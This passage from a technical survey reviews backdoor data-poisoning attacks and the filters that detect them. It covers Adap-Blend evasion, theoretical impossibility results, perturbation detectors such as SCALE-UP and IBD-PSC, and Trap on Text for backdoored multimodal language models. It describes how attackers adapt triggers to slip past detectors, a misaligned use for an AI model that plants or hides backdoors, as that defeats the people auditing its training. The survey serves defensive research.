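SPECTRE's results are the strongest evidence because it had removed almost all the poison from every older attack, while activation clustering and SCAn had each missed at least one attack completely. An ordinary blended attack with the same trigger picture is a close control for Adap-Blend, and SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the ordinary attack's poison. Using less poison does not explain the difference, because SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples when the ordinary attack was cut to 50. After SPECTRE and retraining, Adap-Blend still worked on 69.0% of triggered images and Adap-Patch on 94.8%.

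The new attacks have drawbacks. Without any defence, Adap-Blend worked on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blended attack. Both new attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned samples approached 1,000. On VGG-16, a different network, spectral signatures still removed more than half of the poisoned samples from each. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the Adap-Blend samples, but it also removed none from the ordinary blended attack, so its failure can't be attributed to the new design.

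### Harder to separate, but not identical

Qi and colleagues also used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to fit the best linear boundary between the two groups. The groups were much closer together than under ordinary attacks, but they still differed. The attacks had therefore removed only the difference that the four detectors could find without labels. The researchers leave open whether an attacker who only contributes data can make the groups indistinguishable.

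Some of the remaining difference may lie outside the last hidden layer, which most of these methods use. *FLARE* (2024) compared layers using 2,000 samples from training sets with 10% poison. With a patch trigger that had a different target for each class, the separation between clean and poisoned samples was clear in shallow and middle layers but faded in deeper ones. With a warping trigger that also had a different target for each class, most layers showed no clear separation. *UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of individual neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned samples for each of eleven attacks, including Adap-Blend, and found large shifts. But this comparison relied on knowing which samples were poisoned, and a filter would have to find the relevant neurons without that information.

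Later detectors recovered the signal. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested detectors against Adap-Blend with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. AGPD, a gradient-based detector, caught 97.0% of them at a false positive rate of 0.17%. Yang and colleagues' own method reconstructs each sample's activations as closely as it can from a mixture of clean samples in the same class, subtracts the reconstruction, and looks for a direction that the remainders share. It caught 98.6% at a false positive rate of 3.57%, and at least 98% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

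Both detectors used 30 clean images per class. The two methods in the comparison that need no clean images did worse. The detector from *FLARE* caught at most 1% of the Adap-Blend samples on any of the three datasets. SPECTRE, given the target class and the number of poisoned samples, caught 83.4% on CIFAR-10 but 17.2% on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-10 result is better than the 6.9% that Qi and colleagues measured, probably in part because there was over three times as much poison. Poisoned samples still looked different inside the model in these experiments, but only the detectors with clean images found the difference reliably.

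### A watermark that nobody planted

Even a clear difference does not prove that a sample is poisoned. In a hypothetical dataset, 500 of the 5,000 photographs labelled "harbour" have an agency's logo in the corner, and no other photograph has it. The logo predicts "harbour" perfectly, so the network may learn to rely on it. Anyone could then make the network classify a picture of a bus as a harbour by pasting the logo onto it, although nobody has attacked the dataset.

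Now suppose that an attacker, rather than the agency, added the logo to the same 500 photographs and left their correct labels unchanged. This dataset contains exactly the same 50,000 files as before. A filter that sees only the files and the models trained on them will treat the two datasets identically, so it cannot delete the photographs when an attacker added the logo and keep them when the agency did.

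In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use real networks to argue that detection is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". They also made an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to an image, without changing the training data.

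The conclusion depends on the condition "without assumptions". A defender could tell the two harbour datasets apart using a record of who supplied each file, or the agency's originals. If the attacker had put the logo on buses and labelled them "harbour", a filter could also use the wrong labels as evidence.

Whether deleting the 500 photographs is a mistake also depends on the defender's purpose. If the goal is to find evidence against a supplier, deleting them would be wrong in the natural case. If the goal is to make the model safe, deleting them could be right, because the agency's logo works as a trigger whether or not anyone intended it, and web datasets can contain such unintended backdoors.

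### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since a filter has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attacker's own goal: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on images with the feature when exactly k such images were in the training set, not counting the image under test. The margin is the score of the image's given label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

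s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images, when each feature's strength is measured with the same fixed fraction of its images in the training set. They reason that a model trained without poison should do badly on triggered images with the target label, while a backdoored model does well on them, so g must rise steeply somewhere between no poison and all of it.

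In a made-up example using the harbour dataset, an attacker puts the logo on 500 buses labelled "harbour". The margin on such images rises from −5 without any of them in training to 6 with all of them, an average strength of 11/500, or 0.022. If the logo is on real harbours instead, the network can already recognise most of them without it, so the margin might rise only from 4 to 6, a strength of 0.004. Suppose the dataset also has 500 photographs of an unusual type of boat, and their margin rises from −1 to 5, a strength of 0.012. The method would then pick out the logo if it is on buses, but the boats if the logo is on real harbours.

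So the assumption does not solve the original problem, and a filter that relies on it may delete rare but legitimate examples from an unpoisoned dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed to illustrate a strong feature. They accept this ambiguity because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, and there is no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

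The strength of a known feature is simple to estimate, but here the defender has to discover the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues do this with datamodels, a data-attribution method that estimates how much each training image affects the prediction on each other image. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset. For each image z, they then fitted a weight w_z(i) for every training image i, so that adding up the weights of the images in a given half approximates the resulting network's margin on z. For a group G of p images out of n, the strength of the feature they share is approximately

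(1/p) Σ_{z∈G} [ (1/p) Σ_{i∈G} w_z(i) − (1/(n − p)) Σ_{i∉G} w_z(i) ]

The bracketed expression is the average effect of a group member on z minus the average effect of an outsider. Poisoned images should score highly because each one helps the network give the others the target label. If the weights are accurate enough and the trigger is strongest by a large enough margin, the group with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set.

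Finding that group is computationally hard and p is unknown, so the practical algorithm tries several values of p, runs 1,000 greedy searches for each, and scores images by how often they appear in the solutions. The proof does not cover this algorithm. In most experiments, the researchers then deleted the top-scoring 10% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the deleted images were clean.

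They tested the method in eight CIFAR-10 experiments with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. In one with 1.5% mislabelled poison, the network classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly without filtering. Filtering and retraining raised this to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures and 20.2% for SPECTRE. After filtering, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. ISPL, an earlier defence that assumes training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six experiments. It did worse in the two where clean-label poison had no adversarial perturbations, and in one of those it reached 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the newer method.

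The strongest-feature assumption first failed against an attack with 5% mislabelled poison, where the estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 60.9%. There was so much poison that even half of the dataset taught the model the backdoor fully. Adding one more poisoned image therefore made almost no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. But diagnosing the problem relied on knowing which images were poisoned. A defender would not know this and might have to repeat the training with subsets of several sizes.

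### Spare capacity in the classifier

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) use memorisation capacity to explain when a backdoor is possible. Memorisation capacity is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

A linear classifier gives a small example. Suppose every clean photograph is a point (x₁, x₂, 0), and its true label is the sign of x₁ + x₂. The classifier

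sign(x₁ + x₂ + w₃x₃)

is correct on clean data for any value of w₃. If a watermark sets x₃ to 1, training on mislabelled watermarked examples can drive w₃ down to −10. Every watermarked photograph with x₁ + x₂ below 10 then gets the negative label, and nothing changes for clean photographs. The unused third dimension is the spare capacity.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity, measured on the inputs that the available triggers can produce, is at least one, and cannot succeed if it is zero. For example, capacity is zero for linear classifiers through the origin when clean data fill the whole convex region of possible inputs. The number of poisoned examples sufficient for an attack depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the attacker's target success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can approach zero as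 the dataset grows.

The theorem assumes two labels, no label noise, a learner that fits its training data perfectly, and an attacker who mislabels the poisoned examples, so it does not cover clean-label attacks. It also requires the classifier to stay correct on ordinary data with probability one, which excludes triggers that clean images of the attacked class already contain.

Their more relevant result for filtering is that removing enough poison and learning a classifier that resists triggers are nearly equivalent problems. An algorithm for one can be converted into an algorithm for the other that tolerates somewhat less poison, so switching to robust training does not avoid the difficulty of filtering. Both conversions assume that the learner knows the set of possible triggers, such as all pixel changes below a certain size, and can train against every one of them. Defenders in most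 filtering experiments do not know that set, and even if they did, the training might be computationally intractable. The theory does not involve activations, so it gives no reason to expect poisoned samples to form a cluster.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The most pessimistic result comes from *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024). In its setup, a coin toss decides whether a dataset of N samples is clean or partly poisoned, and a detector must determine which. The paper mainly studies detectors that have access only to the trained model, but its impossibility theorem also covers a detector given the whole dataset and the exact distribution of clean data. The detector must keep its error probability below α for every possible clean distribution and every poison distribution whose overlap with the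 clean one is at most β, where β = 0 means no overlap.

If the number of possible samples |X| is infinite, no detector can guarantee anything better than a coin toss. If |X| is finite but large, the detector needs at least roughly

N ≈ √( β |X| ln(1/2α) )

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean data are drawn uniformly at random from an enormous list of images, and the attacker draws poison the same way from a secret 0.1% of that list. Every poisoned image could also have come from the clean source. The detector can distinguish poisoned data from clean data only once images start to repeat, and the number of samples needed for that is roughly the square root of the secret list's size.

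For β = 0.001 and an error of 10%, the bound is about 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and only about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. Pichler and colleagues also prove a matching positive result for sufficiently small |X| and extend the impossibility result to judging single inputs.

These numbers are for the worst case over all distributions, including ones that look nothing like photographs. The formal definition also does not require the attack to work. In the secret-list example, the poisoned dataset contains only ordinary images, and training on it might not make the model harmful, but a detector that misses it still counts as failing.

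With β = 0 the lower bound disappears, and a detector that knows the clean distribution can always do better than guessing. A mislabeled bus is one such case if clean labels are never wrong, as in Manoj and Blum's setting. But in practice, no defender knows the exact distribution of clean images and labels.

Pichler and colleagues add a small example in which the attack works. Their detector checks one weighted combination of each sample's measurements. An attacker who knows the weights shifts the poisoned samples so that the distribution of that combination stays the same but the classifier's decision boundary moves. With 75 of 150 samples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, and the detector raised no alarm. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a detector needs assumptions. They add that researchers should evaluate detectors against attackers who can adapt to them.

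### Does this make filtering hopeless?

These results don't rule out effective filtering. Pichler and colleagues prove that every detector fails on some combination of data and attack, but they don't prove that any one attack defeats every detector, and they say detection can still work in specific scenarios. Adap-Blend is consistent with this, since it defeated four detectors in 2022 but other detectors later caught it.

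*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that poisoning could ever produce a perfectly hidden backdoor. If a model can learn to recognise triggers from poisoned labels, a defender with access to the model's internals can learn to recognise them too, given as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. Experiments on language models support this. However, the result applies only to backdoors that enter training through the labels alone, and it assumes that someone has already identified triggered examples, which is what a filter has to do.

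A filter also doesn't need to catch every possible attack. Most attackers want a trigger that works reliably, works on any input, and appears rarely enough in the data to escape notice. Each of these aims limits what the attacker can hide, though none guarantees detection.

Qi and colleagues measured how weakening a trigger affects its success and its detection by running STRIP on test images with different versions of the Adap-Patch trigger, at a false positive rate of 10%. STRIP caught 99.0% of the images when the trigger worked on 97.5% of them, 70.0% when it worked on 86.5%, and 5.3% when it worked on 25.6%. This tradeoff applies to triggered inputs after deployment, but training samples can carry a weaker signal. When the researchers used STRIP to filter the training set, it caught only 21.3% of the Adap-Patch samples and 0.7% of the Adap-Blend ones.

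*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger a trigger must be when fewer samples are poisoned, using a single artificial neuron trained on bell-shaped data. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoning rate, so an attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn features, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Weaker triggers also worked on networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when those networks could learn features.

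This is a problem for filters that measure variance. The guarantee for spectral signatures requires a gap between clean and poisoned activations that grows as the inverse square root of the poisoned share. As that share shrinks, the required gap grows faster than the trigger strength a feature-learning model needs. The comparison is loose because the gap is measured in activations and the trigger strength in inputs, and a trained network can amplify a weak trigger. But it suggests that a rare backdoor can succeed at a strength well below the level where the spectral guarantee applies.

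Universality is the easiest aim for an attacker to give up, as TaCT showed. Triggers made for a single input also defeat defences that look for one reusable pattern, as Abbasi and colleagues note. But in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SPECTRE removed at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples from TaCT and from both attacks that used a separate trigger for each image. Images with different triggers can still have similar activations because the network has learned to give them all the same label on a similar basis.

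## Perturbation methods after STRIP (2023–2026)

STRIP perturbs an input by blending it with other images, and it fails when the blending destroys the trigger. Later researchers kept its premise, that a prediction based on a trigger is unusually stable, but looked for perturbations that triggers are more likely to survive. They deleted pixels, brightened images, and amplified or switched off parts of the network. For models that take both text and images as input, they scrambled the text.

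### Deleting everything the prediction does not need

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, look for the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's original output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, by minimising

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m), where x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

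Here x is the image, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and f gives either the network's raw class scores or the features from its last convolutional layer. The first term penalises any change in that output. The second adds up the mask values, so it grows as more pixels are kept. The third, total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

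The deleted areas take a random colour δ, which changes at every step of the optimisation. If they were filled with black, a black pixel would look the same whether the mask kept it or not, so the mask could drop the black half of a black-and-white trigger without changing the image.

The score is the size of the finished mask, ‖m‖₁, and a small mask suggests that the image is poisoned. In a clean picture of a horse, the mask roughly outlines the horse, whereas in a picture with a patch trigger it covers the main part of the patch. Huang and colleagues also found small masks for eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. To check that the rest of each trigger was unnecessary, they kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05, about 40% of the image, and restored the original pixels elsewhere. Networks trained on these reduced triggers still responded to the full ones almost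 as reliably. A network apparently learns only as much of the trigger as it needs to predict the label, and it needs more of the image to recognise a horse.

Like SentiNet, Cognitive Distillation searches for a small region that determines the prediction. Chou and colleagues tested the region by pasting it onto other images, while Huang and colleagues left it in place and deleted its surroundings, so they needed no other images. The region can consist of scattered pixels, and the method works whether or not the trigger and the object support the same class. On training sets with label-consistent poison, which is difficult for SentiNet, it reached an AUROC of 98.8%.

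The method's AUROC on training sets averaged 96.5% across 12 attacks, three datasets and six network designs at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 82.6% for activation clustering and 78.6% for STRIP. STRIP's blending images came from the suspect training set itself, which made little difference in the experiments.

The AUROC varied widely between networks, which the averages do not show. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it was 99.98% on VGG-16 but 74.1% on a 101-layer ResNet. Filtering can also take more computation than training the network. At 100 optimisation steps per image, filtering CIFAR-10 takes five million forward and backward passes, compared with three million for 60 epochs of training.

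Ranking the training images by mask size requires no clean data, but a defender still has to choose a cut-off. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for masks far smaller than the mean or median mask size in the suspect dataset. For checking inputs at run time, they set the threshold one standard deviation below the mean for clean images, using 1% of the clean training data. If clean mask sizes followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 16% of clean images. If 1% of images were poisoned and the threshold caught all of them, only about 6% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

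An attacker can enlarge the masks by using a bigger patch, but the patch has to be about as large as the main object to escape detection. An attacker who controls training can also penalise the network for relying on a few pixels. This enlarged the masks for triggers that change an image's style, but reduced the triggers' success rate to 40% or less.

Small masks also appeared where nobody had planted a trigger. Huang and colleagues computed masks for a gender classifier on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and examined the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. Blond hair and heavy make-up were strongly over-represented among them, which matches a known bias in the dataset. As with the harbour watermark, a small mask indicates a shortcut but doesn't show who put it there.

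### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a run-time check for people who use a hosted model and see only its predicted labels. They multiply all the pixel values of an image by several constants and count how often the label stays the same:

SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|

C(x) is the predicted label, and S is a set of multipliers such as {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and any that would exceed 1 after multiplication are set to 1. A high SPC (scaled prediction consistency) value is suspicious.

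In a made-up example, a clean photograph shows a dog whose fur has pixel values between 0.2 and 0.4, against a background of 0.6. At a multiplier of 3, the background turns white but much of the dog is still visible. At 5 and above, the whole picture is white. If the network predicts "dog" at 3 and "ship" at the other four multipliers, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

A black-and-white checkerboard added to the corner of the picture makes the network predict "frog". Black stays at 0 and white at 1 whatever the multiplier, so the checkerboard remains visible even when the dog no longer is. If the network predicts "frog" all five times, the score is 1. A threshold of 0.5 separates this picture from the one without the checkerboard.

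In tests with six attacks on CIFAR-10, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. The difference came mainly from WaNet and an attack that gives every image its own trigger, where STRIP did no better than guessing. Some classes naturally tolerate brightening better than others, so a second version adjusts the score using 100 clean images per class. This raised the average only to 0.933, so the clean images are hardly necessary.

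The choice of disturbance matters much more. When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of brightening the image, the average fell to 0.724. Brightening also outperforms blending against triggers that work only on certain source classes, because it doesn't mix in content from other classes. Against such a trigger on CIFAR-10, brightening reached an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.617 for STRIP.

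In their theoretical explanation, Guo and colleagues treat the network as a kernel regression, which predicts a label from a weighted average of similar training images. They prove that a triggered image keeps the target label under scaling as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, which is far more poisoning than the 5% to 10% in most of their experiments. They conclude that detection requires the network to overfit the trigger, and they warn that it may degrade sharply when an attack has a low success rate. The check may also fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, where the network probably fits clean images so closely that their predictions become stable too.

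An attacker who controls training can add a term to the training objective that teaches the network not to give the target label to brightened triggers. This cut the detection AUROC to 0.467, worse than guessing, but small amounts of random noise then disabled the backdoor. An attacker who only contributes data could not add this term.

### A filter with an automatic threshold

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) wanted a training-set filter that needs neither clean data nor a threshold chosen by hand. None of the 12 earlier methods they compared met both conditions. They started from SCALE-UP's score, which requires no clean data, but the score performed much worse on their poisoned training sets than Guo and colleagues had found on test images. Its AUROC was 0.503 for a trigger blended over CIFAR-10 images.

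They found two main causes, which the dog example can illustrate. If the trigger were a plain white square instead of a checkerboard, it would vanish as soon as the background turned white, and the poisoned picture could get a low score. A clean picture of a black cat in snow would keep its outline at every multiplier and get a high score.

Pal and colleagues therefore scale only the part of the image where the trigger appears to be. They first subtract a small constant τ from the image, which keeps the trigger's brighter pixels from saturating so soon, and then apply a mask m. Each multiplier contributes +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes, and the score is the average. They used the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12 for the original score. With the same set here, a positive score means the prediction stayed the same for at least six multipliers.

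The defender doesn't know the mask, and finding it would be easier with a list of poisoned images. The method estimates both by alternating between two problems. Let wᵢ be 1 if the filter currently regards image i as poisoned and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be the masked score:

- Choose the labels w to minimise Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, m).
- Choose the mask m to keep the network's output probabilities as stable as possible under scaling for the images with wᵢ = 1, with a penalty on the size of the mask.

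The first sum includes an image's score only if the filter classifies the image as clean. The sum is therefore smallest when images with positive scores are classified as poisoned and those with negative scores as clean, which is why the threshold is zero. The second step fits one mask for the whole dataset, much as Cognitive Distillation fits one for each image.

The table compares the original score, using a threshold of 0.5, with the new filter, which has a built-in threshold of zero. In every training set, 10% of the samples were poisoned, and the figures are averages over three runs.

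| Dataset and attack | Original score: poison caught / clean flagged | New filter: poison caught / clean flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 56.9% / 18.9% | 100% / 15.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, blended image | 12.7% / 18.3% | 99.9% / 10.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 93.7% / 17.8% | 99.6% / 14.3% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 43.9% / 18.5% | 87.9% / 11.3% | 32.9% |
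| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 95.5% / 6.7% | 100% / 0.6% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, blended image | 35.0% / 15.3% | 93.5% / 0.3% | 89.3% |

A filter with high recall can still leave a working backdoor. In the last row, the filter missed 6.5% of the poisoned samples, which left about 0.7% of the remaining training set poisoned, and the backdoor still worked on most triggered images. The WaNet average is also misleading, because the filter probably removed the backdoor in two runs and failed in the third. The standard deviation was 46.6 points, which is what one run near 99% and two near zero would give.

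Because of false alarms, retraining on the filtered data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 9 percentage points, but it had almost no effect on the two larger datasets. Against Adap-Blend, at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, the filter caught 90.4% of the poisoned images but also flagged 12.0% of the clean ones, so about 2% of the flagged images were poisoned. The result is still notable because Adap-Blend had defeated the activation-based filters, and STRIP's AUROC was 0.138, meaning that it usually ranked poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones.

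The filter failed mainly on DFST, an attack that uses an image generator to change the style of the whole picture. Its AUROC on that attack was 0.575, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. A single mask for the whole dataset also seems poorly suited to triggers whose position changes from image to image.

They also tested an attacker who knows the optimised mask and designs a trigger to score low with it. This worked on the existing network. But when they poisoned a fresh dataset with the new trigger and trained a new network, the filter reached an AUROC of 0.955, possibly because the new network led to a different mask, which the attacker could not have known in advance.

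### Amplifying the network's parameters

A network's prediction depends on its parameters as well as on the image, and parameters have no upper limit like the one on pixel brightness. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, therefore leave the image unchanged and scale the network. They work with batch normalisation layers, which standardise a layer's values a and then rescale them with two learned parameters, γ and β:

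b = γ (a − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The defender multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few layers, then in progressively more layers towards the front, and saves each version as a separate network. Scaling starts with the later layers because earlier work suggested that networks often represent complicated triggers there. The defender chooses how many layers to scale by checking that accuracy on a few clean images drops noticeably.

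To check an input, the defender records the label that the original network predicts. The score is the average probability that the n amplified networks give to that same label:

PSC(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(label | x)

An input counts as triggered if its score is above a threshold. If three amplified networks assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to a clean picture's original label, the picture's score is the average, 0.37. A triggered picture with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 scores 0.98.

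Hou and colleagues observed this contrast on CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with BadNets, WaNet and a trigger that rotates or shifts the image. As they amplified more of the 20 layers, confidence fell for clean images but stayed almost constant for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell at nearly the same rate for both. They also tested the method against 13 attacks and report that it was effective and resisted adaptive attacks.

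They also prove that amplifying a single layer enough makes a backdoored network predict the target class for any input, assuming that the layer's values follow a mixture of bell curves. The prediction for a clean picture of a ship must then eventually change to the target class, while a triggered picture already has that label and keeps it. In practice, amplifying one layer can require an unreasonably large factor, so the method modestly changes several layers instead, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

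The theorem also suggests that clean pictures from the target class are a likely source of false alarms. If the target is "bird", ordinary pictures of birds may keep their label under perturbation as consistently as triggered pictures do.

IBD-PSC is a run-time check that requires a few clean images and full access to a network with batch normalisation layers. Hou and colleagues intended it for people who download a model and lack the computing power to repair it. Someone who has trained a network on suspect data could apply its score to the training images, but would still need the clean images to choose the layers.

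### Switching on dropout

*PSBD* also disturbs the network instead of the image, but does so to filter training data. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting, but here the defender trains the network without it and applies it afterwards.

A first attempt measured how much the network's confidence varied over repeated runs with dropout. Poisoned images should vary less, and with BadNets they did. With WaNet, however, they sometimes varied as much as clean images or more. The researchers then looked at whether the predicted label changed, and calculated the share of changed predictions over k runs for a set of images D:

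σ(D) = (number of changed predictions) / (k |D|)

With k = 3 and a suitable dropout rate, this share was about 0.8 for clean CIFAR-10 images and close to zero for poisoned ones, under both BadNets and WaNet. When a clean image's label changed, it almost always changed to the target class.

The paper attributes this to what it calls neuron bias. Dropout removes much of the evidence for a clean image's class, so the network defaults to the class its neurons favour most. This happens even without a backdoor. In one clean network, about 60% of the clean training images whose predictions changed under dropout moved to the same class. Training on poisoned data makes the target class the default, because the network learns a strong connection between the trigger and that class. Clean and poisoned images then produce almost identical feature maps under dropout. On Tiny ImageNet, however, most clean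 images moved to a class other than the target, so the default class does not reliably identify the target.

To filter a dataset, the defender takes these steps:

1. Train a network on all the suspect data without dropout.
2. Add dropout after the residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, and choose a rate at which clean predictions shift and some training predictions do not.
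3. Compare the network's confidence in each training image with dropout off and on.
4. Delete the images whose confidence changes least, using clean validation images as the reference for a normal change.

For example, if the model's confidence on a clean ship image falls from 0.95 to an average of 0.10 over three runs, the change is 0.85, compared with only 0.02 for a poisoned image whose confidence goes from 0.99 to 0.97. The validation images don't need labels, but there have to be enough of them, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used 2,500, equal to 5% of the training set's size. Because PSBD needs these images, Yang and colleagues class it with the detectors that require clean samples.

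The dropout rate must be high enough to change the predictions for clean images, but not so high that it also changes those for poisoned ones. Clean images of the target class may cause false alarms, as with IBD-PSC, because they already have the label that other clean images shift to.

### Scrambling the text and leaving the image alone

Multimodal language models take an image and a question and write an answer. If the trigger is in the image, a defender can perturb the question as much as necessary without damaging the trigger, an option that image classifiers don't offer.

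*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a run-time check based on this idea, called Trap on Text. Like BYE, which came from the same group, it is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The check replaces every token (a word or part of a word) in the question with a random one from the model's vocabulary. The model answers the original and altered questions with the same image, and the check compares the answers in two ways.

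The first comparison is whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. A model that answers "two cats" when asked how many animals there are should answer differently when the question is gibberish, but a backdoored model may write "I can't answer this question" both times when the input contains its trigger.

The second comparison measures confidence drift. Like STRIP, it uses entropy. H is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the steps of an answer. The drift is |H(a) − H(ã)|, where a is the answer to the original question and ã is the answer to the scrambled one. Scrambling more of the question raised the entropy for clean inputs, because the model became less certain what to write, but hardly changed it for triggered inputs. A shared phrase makes an input suspicious, and a drift below a threshold confirms the suspicion.

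Rong and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA and InternVL, on illustrated science questions and questions about diagrams, with 10% of the samples poisoned. On LLaVA with the science questions and a patch trigger, the check reduced attack success from 98.7% to zero, while accuracy on clean questions went from 90.23% to 90.22%. With the check, attack success was at most 0.3% across all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With three defences that try to clean the image before it reaches the model, attack success was at least 69% in every case.

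When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, attack success with the check in place was 4.8% for the patch and 1.7% for a blended trigger. An attacker who varied the wording of the refusal succeeded about 4% of the time. Another attack required both the visual trigger and an unrelated word, "banana", in the question. Scrambling removes that word, so if the backdoor depended on both parts, the model's answer should change and the sample should pass as clean. The check still reduced attack success from 32.0% to 4.5% for the patch, possibly because the model had learned to respond mainly to the image. This is not a demanding test, since the attack was weak even without the check.

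Trap on Text needs no clean reference data, unlike STRIP, IBD-PSC and PSBD. However, it needs the model's token probabilities, a minimum phrase length and a drift threshold, and it doubles the number of answers the model must generate. The main experiments all used one fixed refusal as the target output. A backdoor that gives a different false answer to each question would leave fewer repeated phrases to find. The check could also flag harmless responses in tasks such as captioning, where the image determines most of the answer and the response may change little when the prompt is scrambled.

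## Filters meant for any trigger, and how they scored when retested (2021–2026)

Most of the filters described so far rely on the trigger behaving in a particular way, such as forming a cluster in one layer or surviving brightening. Several later filters are meant to work on any trigger. They use signals that every training run produces, such as each sample's loss over time, the activations of every layer, or gradients. The original papers report recall close to 100%. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues retested two of these filters, FLARE and AGPD, and found average recalls between 33% and 71%.

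### Samples that the network learns first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses the loss. It starts from the observation that networks usually learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, so the loss of the poisoned samples falls first. To widen the gap, the method holds each sample's loss ℓ near a threshold γ early in training, by minimising

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Training lowers a sample's loss as usual until it falls below γ, when the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. With γ = 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for the sample's label), the loss of clean samples stays near γ, while that of strongly poisoned samples still drops below it. The defender sets aside a small group of samples with the lowest loss, then continues training on the rest while raising the loss on this group without limit, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.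 *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that, in tests with ten attacks, the resulting models did as well as models trained on clean data.

Unlike a filter, this method can miss many poisoned samples, because it needs only enough of them to unlearn from. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used the low-loss rule as a filter on CIFAR-10. It caught 89.7% of BadNets samples, but only 18.9% of WaNet samples and less than 0.1% of Adap-Blend samples. Their error rates imply that they flagged 5,000 images each time, which was the true number of poisoned samples in most of the tests. A real defender wouldn't know this number and would probably do worse. They attribute the failures to triggers that take the network more epochs (passes over the data) to learn.

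In some attacks, poisoned samples tend to have higher loss than clean ones, the opposite of what the low-loss rule assumes. Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a computed trigger, and it needs only 25 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that the loss of Narcissus samples stayed above that of clean samples throughout training. Samples poisoned with a source-specific trigger also often had higher loss than clean ones. In the *RPP* (2026) tests, the low-loss rule caught 1.8% of Narcissus samples.

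### Telltale: the spectrum of a loss curve

Gao, who also led the work on STRIP, and the other researchers concluded that the level of the loss is unreliable but that its movement over time might still give poison away. Their filter, Telltale, needs no clean data. It has four steps:

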